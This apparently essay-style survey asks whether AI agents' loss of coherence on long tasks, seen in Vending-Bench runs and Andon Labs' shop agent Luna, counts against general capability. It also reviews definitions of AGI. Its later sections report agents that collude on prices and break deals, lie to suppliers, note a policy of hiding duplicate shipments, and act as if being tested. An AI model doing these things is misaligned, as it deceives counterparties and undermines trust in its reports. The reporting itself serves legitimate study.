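# Loss of coherence over long agentic tasks as evidence against general capability

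## The objection and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal set by a person, repeatedly taking an action and using the result to choose the next one. People use agents to write software, do research and, in a few experiments, run small businesses. These tasks can last days or months, and during them agents have drifted from their instructions, repeated themselves or broken down completely. Some people take this as evidence that present AI systems are not generally capable, however well they do on hard problems that can be solved quickly.

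Two events of 2026 show why the failures puzzle people. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reported that in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the language model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. In August The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) described Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna. The startup Andon Labs had given Luna $100,000, a company card and one instruction, to make a profit. Luna lost the staff rota the day after opening. It ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 out in the shop. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it, while one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. By August the shop had made sales but no profit, though Andon Labs says it never expected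 one.

The comparison is looser than it looks. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not among the newest models even then. The proof was also long, at 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and a shopkeeper has no comparable check. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, describes the puzzle more carefully. Models can now solve, in one go, reasoning problems that would have counted as research a few years ago. But when the same models work in a loop on a job of several hours, they lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done or drift from the goal. The survey calls this difference in performance the horizon gap.

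### The objection in four premises

The idea that models lack staying power goes back at least to early 2025. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, which introduced a test where models run a simulated vending machine, asked why systems with such strong exam results had not become "digital co-workers" that do most remote work. They passed on a speculation by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the missing piece is long-term coherence. That is a hunch about usefulness, and it takes more to get from there to a verdict on general capability. Spelled out, the objection needs four premises:

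1. General capability includes pursuing a goal over long periods.
2. Present AI systems lose coherence when they try to do so.
3. The fault lies in the systems, and not in the tests or the tools.
4. The fault is not a shortfall of degree that is already disappearing.

From these it concludes that present systems are not generally capable, and that more progress of the present kind will not make them so.

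A critic can reject any of the four steps. One might hold that general capability means breadth, so that a system able to do a little of everything qualifies even if it can do none of it for long. One might accept that the shop is doing badly but blame poor judgement rather than a loss of coherence. Or one might blame the set-up. Two doctors who tried to buy mugs at Andon Market in June found Luna offline and an employee who was not authorised to take payment. They then spent about two weeks emailing Luna, through failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken. The people who set up the shop are surely responsible for some of these problems, along with the agent.

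If the other three premises hold, present systems already fall short of general capability, regardless of any progress next year. Premise 4 adds the claim that these systems lack an ability, rather than having only a little of it. A new employee who can manage a two-week project but not yet a two-year one has less project-management ability than a senior colleague, but we wouldn't say the employee lacks it.

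### Agents, harnesses, context windows and tiers

Premise 3 depends on where the system ends and its tools begin, and writers on agents draw that line in different places. Backlund and Petersson use "agent" for the whole program that lets a language model act, including its loop and memory tools. Chen and colleagues use it only for the model and the prompting that turns its output into actions. They call the software around the agent the harness, which includes the control loop, the tools, the notes and memory, the rules for retrying after a failure, and any helper agents. The distinction matters because the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. If Luna's harness had shown the model the attendance policy every Monday, the lateness might have come up months earlier, with no change to the model.

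The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The agent's instructions, its past actions and their results all share this space. When they outgrow it, the harness has to drop some of the text, summarise it, or move it to a store the agent can search.

A capability tier is a level in a scheme that classifies AI systems by how general and how able they are. Several such schemes exist, and each gives a system one label, even though a system can be much better at some tasks than others. A hypothetical system might outperform 99 out of 100 professionals at nine kinds of one-hour task, but almost none of them at a tenth kind, running a project for three months. It would rank near the top if the scheme averaged its results and near the bottom if the scheme required competence at everything, and the results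 alone can't show which rule is right.

The objection tends to assume the stricter rule, with some justification. Pursuing a goal over a long period is more than a tenth ability to grade alongside the other nine, because almost any large job draws on those nine in sequence. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on how agents fail, finds that competence at the parts of a task does not reliably lead to success at the whole. Its starkest example is TravelPlanner, a 2024 test that asks for travel plans of several days under many constraints. GPT-4 produced an acceptable final plan 0.6% of the time, although it met any single constraint far more often. Stronger reasoning models later reached about 10%, and the best system reached about 65% with outside programs to verify and criticise the plans. Assigning a tier based on this test would require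 deciding whether those programs count as part of the system.

### Coherence and the ways of losing it

Coherence means that an agent's actions stay consistent with one goal, one plan and what has already happened. This definition is close to that of Chen and colleagues, who speak of "a single evolving representation of the goal and the plan toward it". The representation has to evolve because a plan that could never change would be a bad one. An agent that follows its goal and plan but acts as if a past delivery had never arrived is not coherent, because its actions are inconsistent with what has already happened.

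An agent can lose coherence in several ways. Suppose a school asks an agent to move its 12,000-book library to a new building by the end of August for no more than £4,000.

- Drift is a gradual move away from the assigned goal or from earlier commitments. The agent compares removal firms in May, haggles over shelving in June, and by July spends its days on a reading campaign that nobody asked for.
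- Looping is repeating the same actions or thoughts without progress. The removal firm's automatic reply gives Monday as the day the office reopens. The agent writes again, gets the same reply, and has sent sixty emails by Monday.
- Forgetting is acting as if an earlier instruction, promise or fact did not exist. In May the librarian asks the agent to keep every local-history pamphlet. In July it sends three boxes of them for recycling.
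- Stopping early is treating an unfinished job as done. The agent reports a successful move when the van drives off, with 3,000 books still in the old building.
- A compounding error is a mistake that makes later mistakes more likely or more costly. The agent writes down 300 feet of shelving as 300 metres. It orders more than three times too much, runs out of money and cancels the van.
- Derailment is a breakdown from which the run does not recover. One delivery goes missing, the agent concludes that the school has closed, and it spends the rest of the summer winding up the project.

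These terms overlap. Derailment describes how a run ends, whatever the cause, so an agent that notices it has sent sixty emails and phones instead has looped without derailing. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on web, operating-system, database and robotics tasks. They sorted the failures into seven categories and allowed a failed run to fall under more than one. They describe three categories as rare in short tasks: forgetting a constraint, building on an earlier error, and running out of memory.

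Their examples also show that forgetting can have different causes. In one, a shopping agent filtered for new goods and much later put a "Renewed" item in the basket, although the instruction to buy new was still in its context window. In another, an agent scrolling through a list lost the early entries because the history no longer fit in the window. A larger window might fix the second problem but would not fix the first. Luna's lapse fits neither description, because the attendance policy was in its memory store and Luna acted on it once Andon Labs asked it to search there.

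Drift is harder to measure, because someone has to specify what the agent would have done without it. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measures it as departure from a neutral baseline, either when the agent meets competing goals or after it has pursued another goal as a means to an end. All the agents in that study drifted more in settings that combined long stretches of adaptive work with adversarial pressure. Newer models seem steadier in some conditions. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents trading stocks for a fictional hedge fund kept to the goal of profit under pressure, but when given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted too and failed to correct course. Whether an agent keeps to its goal thus depends partly on the text the harness gives it, which makes premise 3 harder to test.

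### Long tasks, long contexts and long-term memory

Chen and colleagues distinguish long tasks, long contexts and long-term memory, which are often treated as one thing, by asking what each is a property of. Task length is a property of the task, and means the number of decisions or actions that must be taken in sequence to complete it. A long context is a property of the model and the machinery that serves it, and means that the model can attend to a lot of text at once. Long-term memory is a property of the whole system, and means that information from one step or session is still available at a later one, whether in the context window, a searchable store or the model's weights.

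A long task, a long context and long-term memory can each occur without the others. Backlund and Petersson's vending-machine runs exceeded 20 million tokens, but in most experiments the model saw only the latest 30,000, so it worked on a long task with a short context. A model with a very large context window has no long-term memory if nothing carries over between sessions. A chatbot that remembers a user's taste in restaurants has long-term memory even if it has never been given a long task.

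Counting the steps an agent takes makes a task seem longer when the agent is clumsy. Wang and colleagues therefore count the fewest effective actions a perfect agent would need. By their count, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight steps, however many a given agent uses. An agent that spends fifty actions failing at one simple sub-task has repeatedly failed at a short task. Another common measure of task length is the time a person would need. The 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model is predicted to succeed half the time, uses this measure. For the objection, a long task is one whose steps depend on one another and which would take a skilled person hours or longer.

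The distinction changes how one reads the evidence. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a 2025 study of web agents that succeeded 40–50% of the time on short versions of a task and less than 10% of the time on the same task inside a longer history. The necessary facts were still in the context window, but the agents lost track of the objective and fell into loops. Those rates are out of date for current models, but the comparison is still well designed because it varies the context and holds the task fixed.

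Coherence can also fail for reasons that have little to do with length. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined 914 failures in which a coding agent's edits were at fault. Coherence collapsed in 63.7% of the longest quarter of runs, against 21.7% of the shortest. The length of a run may be a result of the collapse rather than its cause, since an agent that thrashes about takes longer to finish. One type of collapse, which made up about a tenth of the failures, had no link with length. In those runs the agent wrote a correct fix early and then ruined it by trying to improve it.

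### Three cases at the edge of the definition

Suppose an agent runs a lemonade stand and decides to undercut the stand across the road until its rival closes. It sells below cost every day, keeps exact accounts, reorders sugar on time, and goes bankrupt in the ninth week with the rival still in business. The agent fails completely because it lacks judgement, but it is coherent throughout because every action serves one goal through one plan.

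Lost coherence is sometimes hard to distinguish from a poor plan. Suppose the agent learned in week three that the rival had far more money, but carried on as if it didn't know. Its actions would no longer fit what had already happened, and the case would begin to look like lost coherence. Anthropic describes a similar real case from a shop in its offices. An agent called Claudius sold Coke Zero for $3.00 beside a fridge where employees could take the same drink for free, and did not change course when a customer pointed this out. The price list is compatible with either a poor pricing plan, consistently followed, or a failure to take in a fact.

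Suppose an agent sells seeds by post and a postal strike begins. It switches to collection from a local market, writes to its customers, refunds those who live too far away and cancels the next order of padded envelopes. Its behaviour is now very different, but it is still coherent because it has kept its goal, changed its behaviour in response to events, and followed the change through. Leaving the envelopes on order would have been a small incoherence. A test that compared the agent's actions with its original plan would wrongly judge the agent incoherent.

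A model that breaks a promise may still be following a coherent plan. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between simulated vending businesses in which the model GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Selling below that price contradicted its earlier commitment, but if the suggestion was a ruse, doing so was consistent with a plan to win.

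An agent that does almost nothing is hard to assess for coherence. Suppose an agent has to run a shop at a profit, and every morning for a year it checks the balance, writes "no action needed" in its notes and waits for the next day. It never contradicts itself, forgets anything or breaks a promise, so it would get a perfect score on a test that counted contradictions. The definition handles this case better, but only because it includes the goal, and waiting is consistent with making a profit only if there is something to wait for. But an agent that attempts little still has few chances to make mistakes, so a measure of coherence means little without a measure of how much the agent attempted.

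Failing at a long task is therefore different from losing coherence, and either can happen without the other. The lemonade stand failed even though it was run coherently. An agent that forgets it has ordered umbrellas, orders them again and sells both lots in a wet fortnight has succeeded despite losing coherence. Both problems can also occur in a single run. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses "meltdown" for the point at which an agent passes from coherent but incorrect behaviour into looping, self-contradiction and invented tool results. The closing bank balance is not enough to distinguish these cases. *AutoVend* (2026), another test with simulated vending machines, tracks separate parts of the business on the grounds that final outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Supporting premise 2 therefore requires a record of what the agent did during the task.

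## Whether sustained pursuit of a goal is part of general intelligence

Premise 1 of the objection is that general capability includes pursuing a goal over long periods. Researchers who define general intelligence disagree about this, though few employers would dispute it about an employee. Some researchers have also departed from their own earlier work. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has co-written three accounts of the subject since 2007, and each treats time differently.

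### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that observes and acts, including a person. The agent and its environment take turns. In each cycle the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent answers with an action. Its goal is to collect as much reward as it can, so chess, an exam or a seed business all fit the scheme once someone has specified what earns the reward. The agent's intelligence is then

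$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
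- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with each extra bit, so simple environments count most.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the weighted sum over all the environments, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

$V$ accounts for time because it is the expected value of the infinite sum $r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \dots$, where $r_i$ is the reward in cycle $i$. Legg and Hutter considered the usual alternative, which gives each reward a fixed fraction of the weight of the one before. With a fraction of 0.95, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. They rejected any such limit because, however far ahead an agent looks, some task requires it to look further. For example, looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

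One example shows how much the result depends on when measurement stops. A quick agent finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every cycle. A patient agent spends 80 cycles exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, and the patient agent does not catch up until cycle 640. In another example, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward or climb for none. Sliding down in the next cycle earns sixteen times what resting would earn then, but an agent that looks only one cycle ahead never chooses to climb.

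The formula therefore supports premise 1, but only as a matter of degree, because it sets no minimum score for intelligence. An agent that lost coherence after a thousand cycles would miss any later reward but keep what it had already received. Legg and Hutter even rank a crude learner, which looks one cycle ahead and remembers only which action brought the most reward after each observation, above IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. They rank it higher because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment, whereas Deep Blue can look many moves ahead only in chess.

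How much a lack of endurance lowers an agent's score depends on how the environments are weighted, which is disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects giving simpler ones more weight. The score is also hard to turn into a practical test because, as Legg and Veness (2011) explain in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, a computer can only approach its value in the limit.

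### Ranking systems by the length of task

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system at least as capable as a person at most tasks. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo (2023) proposes a more practical definition that includes a length of time. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-second AGI would have to beat people at recognising objects and answering trivia questions, and a one-hour AGI would have to beat them at taking exams, writing short articles and doing most tasks in white-collar jobs. A one-month AGI would have to be better at carrying out medium-term plans coherently, such as founding a startup. Ngo stops at one year because he thinks people can nearly always divide longer projects into parts that don't need the whole context.

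In 2023 Ngo judged that existing systems were one-second AGIs and close to being one-minute AGIs. He expected that at the end of 2025 the best humans would still be better at "robustly pursuing a plan over multiple days". Under his scheme, though, a system that fails at month-long tasks can still count as an AGI for shorter ones. He proposed the scheme because he thought a single threshold for AGI was becoming less useful.

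The t in t-AGI measures the human's time, not the system's. Ngo confirmed in the comments that the framework compares what AI can do in any amount of time with what people can do in a limited time. A system that took ten minutes to write an app that would take an expert a day would get credit for a one-day task without having pursued a goal for a day. Another commenter objected that month-long tasks differ too much to share a tier. Summarising a 10,000-page book takes a person a month, and designing a new kind of laser sensor might too, but only the design work requires someone to build up new concepts that depend on one another. Ngo agreed that AI would not become able to do all such tasks at once, but expected the gaps to be shorter than people would otherwise think.

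### Bratman on plans

The philosophy of action offers a different kind of support for the premise. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argues that human beings are planning agents. Someone who decides in March to move house in June doesn't reconsider the decision every morning. The decision rules out a holiday in June and raises smaller problems, such as finding a van. Plans begin incomplete, and people fill them in as they go. Plans also have inertia, meaning that people can revise them but need a reason to.

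Bratman gives two reasons why people need plans. Deliberation takes time and attention, so nobody can reconsider everything at each moment. People also have to coordinate, both with others and with themselves at later times. In the library example, the removal firm can reserve a van for August only if the school will still want to move then.

Bratman's account fits the definition of coherence used here, which allows a plan to change in response to events. But it describes human agency, and Bratman accepts that some creatures act purposefully without being planning agents. His point that deliberation takes time and effort may also matter less for a system that can reconsider everything in a few seconds. Such a system would still need to coordinate with others. An agent that drew up an ideal staff rota from scratch every morning would be a bad manager, because the staff need to know on Monday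 whether they are working on Thursday. Bratman's argument therefore supports the claim that endurance matters for the work people want agents to do more strongly than the claim that intelligence requires it.

### Capability and autonomy in "Levels of AGI"

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the second account that Legg co-wrote, has no explicit requirement about time. It classifies systems by performance and generality. An "Emerging" system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of adults with the relevant skill, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. To count as general at a given level, a system has to reach that level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper wants a test to cover properties such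 as language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social intelligence and creativity, but does not list endurance.

*Levels of AGI* (2023) grades autonomy separately from capability, on a scale that runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that no capability tier requires autonomy. A critic of the premise that sustained pursuit of a goal is part of general intelligence might conclude that running a shop unattended is a matter of autonomy and has no bearing on capability.

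That conclusion goes too far. The autonomy scale describes how people and a system divide the work, and the owner of a very capable system may choose to supervise its every step. The system's ability to pursue a goal for three months is a separate matter, and Morris and colleagues say that a system's tier should depend on its potential, whether or not anyone deploys it. They also discuss a test proposed by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which a system gets $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. They suggest that this idea of capable AI probably corresponds to their "Competent" tier. Luna started with the same sum and a much easier target. Morris and colleagues did not build a test for their tiers, but endurance can count towards a tier if whoever builds one includes long tasks.

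They also leave open how much a single failure matters. They write that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. But they expect the required pass rate to be below 100%, because individual people are generally intelligent even though their abilities are uneven too.

The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's criticism that the levels make generality all or nothing. They propose five grades of generality, based on the range of tasks a system has mastered. On such a scale, poor endurance might lower a system's grade without making it narrow. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) includes durations in its tiers. Its "Self-Improving AI" has to keep improving for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain, and one of the requirements for "Baby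 AGI" covers at least 30 days.

### One ability or the product of several

Lists of mental abilities offer another way to test the premise. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems out of 100 on ten equally weighted abilities, taken from a theory of human intelligence that psychologists built by analysing which test scores rise and fall together. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 and its GPT-5 scored 57.

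Both models scored 0 out of 10 for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience. The tests include recalling the name of someone met yesterday and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. Both scored 4 out of 10 for retrieving what they had stored, with all 4 points for producing ideas fluently and none for avoiding invented facts. These results are too old to describe current models, but Hendrycks and colleagues' division of abilities still bears on whether sustained pursuit of a goal is part of general intelligence. Their ten abilities do not include staying with a goal, and planning is one of five parts of on-the-spot reasoning. They also treat "Self-Sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, as a separate milestone that might come before or after AGI.

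*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), the third account that Legg co-wrote, also lists ten faculties. It spreads endurance more widely, since several of these faculties would help an agent through a long task. Executive functions include planning and maintaining a goal, and attention includes sustaining focus over time. Memory includes prospective memory (remembering to do something when the moment comes), and metacognition includes noticing and correcting one's own errors. In the library example, the agent that took up a reading campaign failed to maintain its goal, the agent that sent sixty emails failed to notice an error, and the agent that recycled the pamphlets had a lapse of prospective memory.

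Coherence thus seems to depend on several abilities, but testing each one separately may not reveal a lack of coherence. A driver who can steer, brake and read road signs may still be unsafe after nine hours at the wheel. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, but say researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to performance in practice. They also recommend testing a system on the whole job before deploying it.

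Reynolds (2025) points out in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a single test can't show whether an ability lasts. A model might score 70% on reasoning problems today and 30% on similar ones tomorrow, and a test given only today would miss the drop. Reynolds would therefore repeat the tests after delays, check whether a system retains what it has learned, and measure whether its errors decline over repeated attempts. The possibility of such a drop is a good reason to measure endurance separately, even if no single faculty is responsible for it.

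### People forget things too

People often lose coherence, missing appointments, abandoning half-written novels and needing a deadline to finish their tax returns. Ngo remarks that humans still struggle with coherence over time, although evolution presumably selected strongly for it. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* (2025) argues that any sensible definition has to include at least the average person. If so, general intelligence can't require a standard of endurance that most people would fail.

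Ordinary lapses don't defeat premise 1, but they do mean that the required standard is a human one, which is still fairly high. An adult who forgets every birthday in the family may keep a job, pay the rent and keep the children's vaccinations up to date for twenty years. The standard also depends on which humans are used for comparison. Morris and colleagues compare systems with adults who have the relevant skill, Ngo with experts, and Burnell and colleagues with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. A system might run a shop better than most people who finished secondary school but worse than most shopkeepers.

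People also get a lot of help from diaries, colleagues and reminders. Burnell and colleagues say that people being compared with an AI system should have at least the same tools. Hendrycks and colleagues are warier of tools. They use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a strength covers for a weakness, such as using a very large context window in place of long-term memory, and they doubt that this substitute works for tasks that build up days or weeks of context. That suspicion is hard to apply only to machines, since a project manager's calendar also makes up for a limited memory. It is more useful to ask how much the person or system using a tool has to contribute. A calendar only helps someone who remembers to look at it, and Luna did not look up its own attendance policy unprompted.

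Severe amnesia is a hard case for the view that general intelligence includes sustained pursuit of a goal. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a young man with epilepsy. Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that Molaison's IQ was 112, slightly higher than before the operation. But he could read the same magazine again and again without finding it familiar, and half an hour after lunch he did not remember having eaten. If general intelligence required the ability to carry a project through several weeks, Molaison would have lost his in the operation, but few people would describe the case that way.

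A defender of the premise can reply that an IQ test consists of short problems and takes an hour or two, so it could not have measured what Molaison had lost. He also could not have run a shop. Some patients with frontal lobe damage show a similar pattern without severe amnesia. Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess (1991) described three who did well on intelligence tests but had great difficulty organising a set of simple errands in a shopping street. Such cases show that high measured intelligence can survive without the ability to manage a long or loosely structured task, but not that the person is as capable as before. They are strong evidence against premise 1 if it is about intelligence, and much weaker evidence if it is about the range of things a person or system can do.

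### The strong form and the weak form

The strong form of premise 1 is that a system that can't sustain pursuit of a goal is not general at all. The weak form is that this ability is one component of general capability, so a system that lacks it is less general.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) gives a way to put the difference in numbers, although it uses "coherence" to mean balance between abilities, not consistency over time. It takes the ten scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave each model and combines them using different kinds of average. In a plain average, a strength in one ability makes up for a weakness in another. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so one very low score pulls down the overall score. A harmonic mean is stricter still, and the strictest rule takes the lowest score.

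GPT-5 scores 58% on the plain average, 16% on the geometric mean and 0% on the harmonic mean. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so the 16% is above zero only because Fourati replaces GPT-5's zero for memory storage with a tiny positive number. The choice of average also determines how much an improvement in memory storage counts. If that score rose from 0% to 30% and the other nine stayed as Hendrycks and colleagues reported them, the plain average would rise from 57% to 60%, while the geometric mean without Fourati's substitution would rise from 0% to about 54%.

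Fourati defends the stricter averages by arguing that abilities depend on one another, so the weakest can limit the whole system. This is plausible for long jobs but less so for short ones, since a system that can't keep a project going for a month may still be able to diagnose a rash or find the flaw in a proof.

Reynolds comes closer to defending the strong form, arguing that a system unable to retain anything is "missing something constitutive" of general intelligence. But the argument concerns retaining abilities and information, which is only part of staying with a goal. Reynolds also accepts that stability is a matter of degree, and assigns memory storage an illustrative weight of 7%, less than the 10% in the scheme Reynolds criticises.

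If the strong form is true and present systems lack endurance, they are not generally capable. But a system that can work coherently for an afternoon has some endurance, so the argument needs a threshold for how much is enough. The most defensible threshold is what an ordinary adult manages with ordinary aids. Burnell and colleagues support a conclusion of this kind when they write that lagging behind people in even one faculty would show that a system cannot match the generality of human intelligence. That claim is narrower than saying the system has no general capability, because a system could still be general to a lesser degree.

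The weak form has much better support. It fits Legg and Hutter's formula, Ngo's tiers and any list of abilities that includes goal maintenance, and the cases of brain injury don't contradict it. On this view, a critic can say that a system that proves theorems but can't keep a rota has a serious gap in its abilities and shouldn't yet be put in charge of a shop. But the critic can't conclude from that gap alone that the system is not generally capable.

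## What happens when models run simulated businesses

Simulated businesses provide the most controlled evidence on premise 2, the claim that present AI systems lose coherence over long periods. A researcher can give every model the same money, market and number of days, then repeat the simulation to see whether each model does equally well again. Nobody can rerun a real business, such as the office shop in Anthropic's Project Vend or the ventures that models invent in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

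### Vending-Bench in early 2025

The original Vending-Bench, from February 2025, inspired most of the later tests but is now mainly of historical interest. An agent started with $500 and an empty vending machine, and paid $2 a day for the machine's location. It searched the web for products, ordered them from wholesalers by email (another language model wrote the replies), and told a helper agent to fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Simulated customers' purchases varied with the price, season and day of the week. Because the agent saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of the run, it had a notepad, a store of labelled facts and a searchable database. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent failed to pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

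The designers ran each model five times and measured its net worth (cash plus the wholesale value of unsold stock). One person also played once, with no advance knowledge of how the simulation worked.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average days until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 | 67 |
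| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made far more money than the person, partly because it noticed that sales rose on certain days, a pattern the person missed. But in its worst run it sold nothing. The comparison is rough, because a single human run can't show how much people vary, and this one covered fewer days than most of Sonnet's. Still, the person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they tried, whereas every model had at least one run that derailed.

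### How one run came apart

Sonnet's shortest run went wrong over a delivery. The supplier had emailed an expected date, and on that date the agent assumed the goods were already in storage. In the simulation, they could arrive later in the day, after the agent had started work. When the agent told its helper to fill the machine, the helper reported that there was nothing to put in it.

A person would probably have waited for the delivery email or checked again the next morning. The agent concluded that the business had failed and declared it closed, but the simulation did not allow this and kept charging the $2 fee. By message 311 of 1,076 the agent was emailing about unauthorised charges, and by message 359 it was reporting a cyber crime to the FBI. It answered repeated automatic prompts to continue its mission by saying that the business was dead, and later that the business was physically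 non-existent and its quantum state had collapsed. At message 471 it declared that no further response was possible, and its last message was empty.

The designers traced many of the other failures to the same misreading, though the agents reacted to it differently. In its worst run, o3-mini stopped calling its tools correctly and typed their names as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro believed it had only a few dollars left when it still had about half its money. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its payment and threatened legal action every day, at first with 30 days' notice and eventually with one second's. Some agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash spent hundreds of messages lamenting its situation, then noticed the date on a delivery email, realized the goods had arrived, and went back to selling.

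The original mistake was small and easy to fix, so these runs are good evidence that the models of early 2025 lost coherence and did not merely trade badly. The amount of money lost barely reflects this, though. By its own count, the agent that wrote to the FBI had lost $24 and still had $476, which matches Sonnet's worst result in the table and is about $100 more than Haiku's average.

### Whether the agents ran out of memory

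Full context windows do not appear to explain these breakdowns. The designers compared the day each model's 30,000-token window filled up with the day its sales stopped. On average, Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its window was full, and Haiku's stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory did worse than agents with less.

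These results count against the idea that the agents broke down because they had too much text to process. All of the models could accept at least 100,000 tokens, and some kept performing well for weeks after their context windows filled up. The results are weaker evidence against forgetting as the cause, because an agent with a full window might lose a supplier's terms on day 60 and not need them until day 100. Nine averages are also a small sample for a correlation.

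### The rise in scores on Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* replaced the original test in November 2025. The agent still starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, but a run now lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may quote absurd prices, try to substitute different goods or go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders, and is told that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. The leaderboard shows each model's average over five runs.

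The best model in November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, finished with about $5,500. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was averaging $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, which cost about an eighth as much to run as Astra. In November 2026, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with $16,484.

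Newer models do not always score higher. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, against $11,182 for the older Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged $5,422. Its successor, Fable 5.2, came twelfth with $9,628 and seems to have acted all year as if it might be in a test. According to 新智元, it recalled details from the Vending-Bench paper, treated a supplier's closure as a trap, and treated the businesses it dealt with as possibly fake. It placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices and paid 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thought this caution explained only part of the poor result, and the model also had memory problems. A low score can therefore reflect both a loss of coherence and a cautious strategy that the agent followed quite consistently.

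The strongest models no longer seem to get worse as the simulated year goes on. Andon Labs says that they use their tools at a steady rate throughout and find good prices by bargaining persistently or switching to better suppliers. But they still earn far less than they could. The research group Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a good strategy would earn roughly $63,000 in the year, about four times what Gemini 4 Carbon made. Andon Labs calculated that figure by assuming earnings of about $206 a day for 302 days, not by measuring a person's results. It is a reasonable guide to what a good player could make, but it doesn't show that a typical shopkeeper would make that much.

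Models still make small memory errors in successful runs. Andon Labs says that models misremember prices all the time, so it counts a false statement to a supplier as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window or the agent's reasoning shows that it invented the number. Opus 5.5 lied by this standard when it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its old prices. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes. This kind of dishonesty takes some coherence, because the agent has to keep track of the truth, the false story and the goal.

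### MerchantBench and two kinds of coherence

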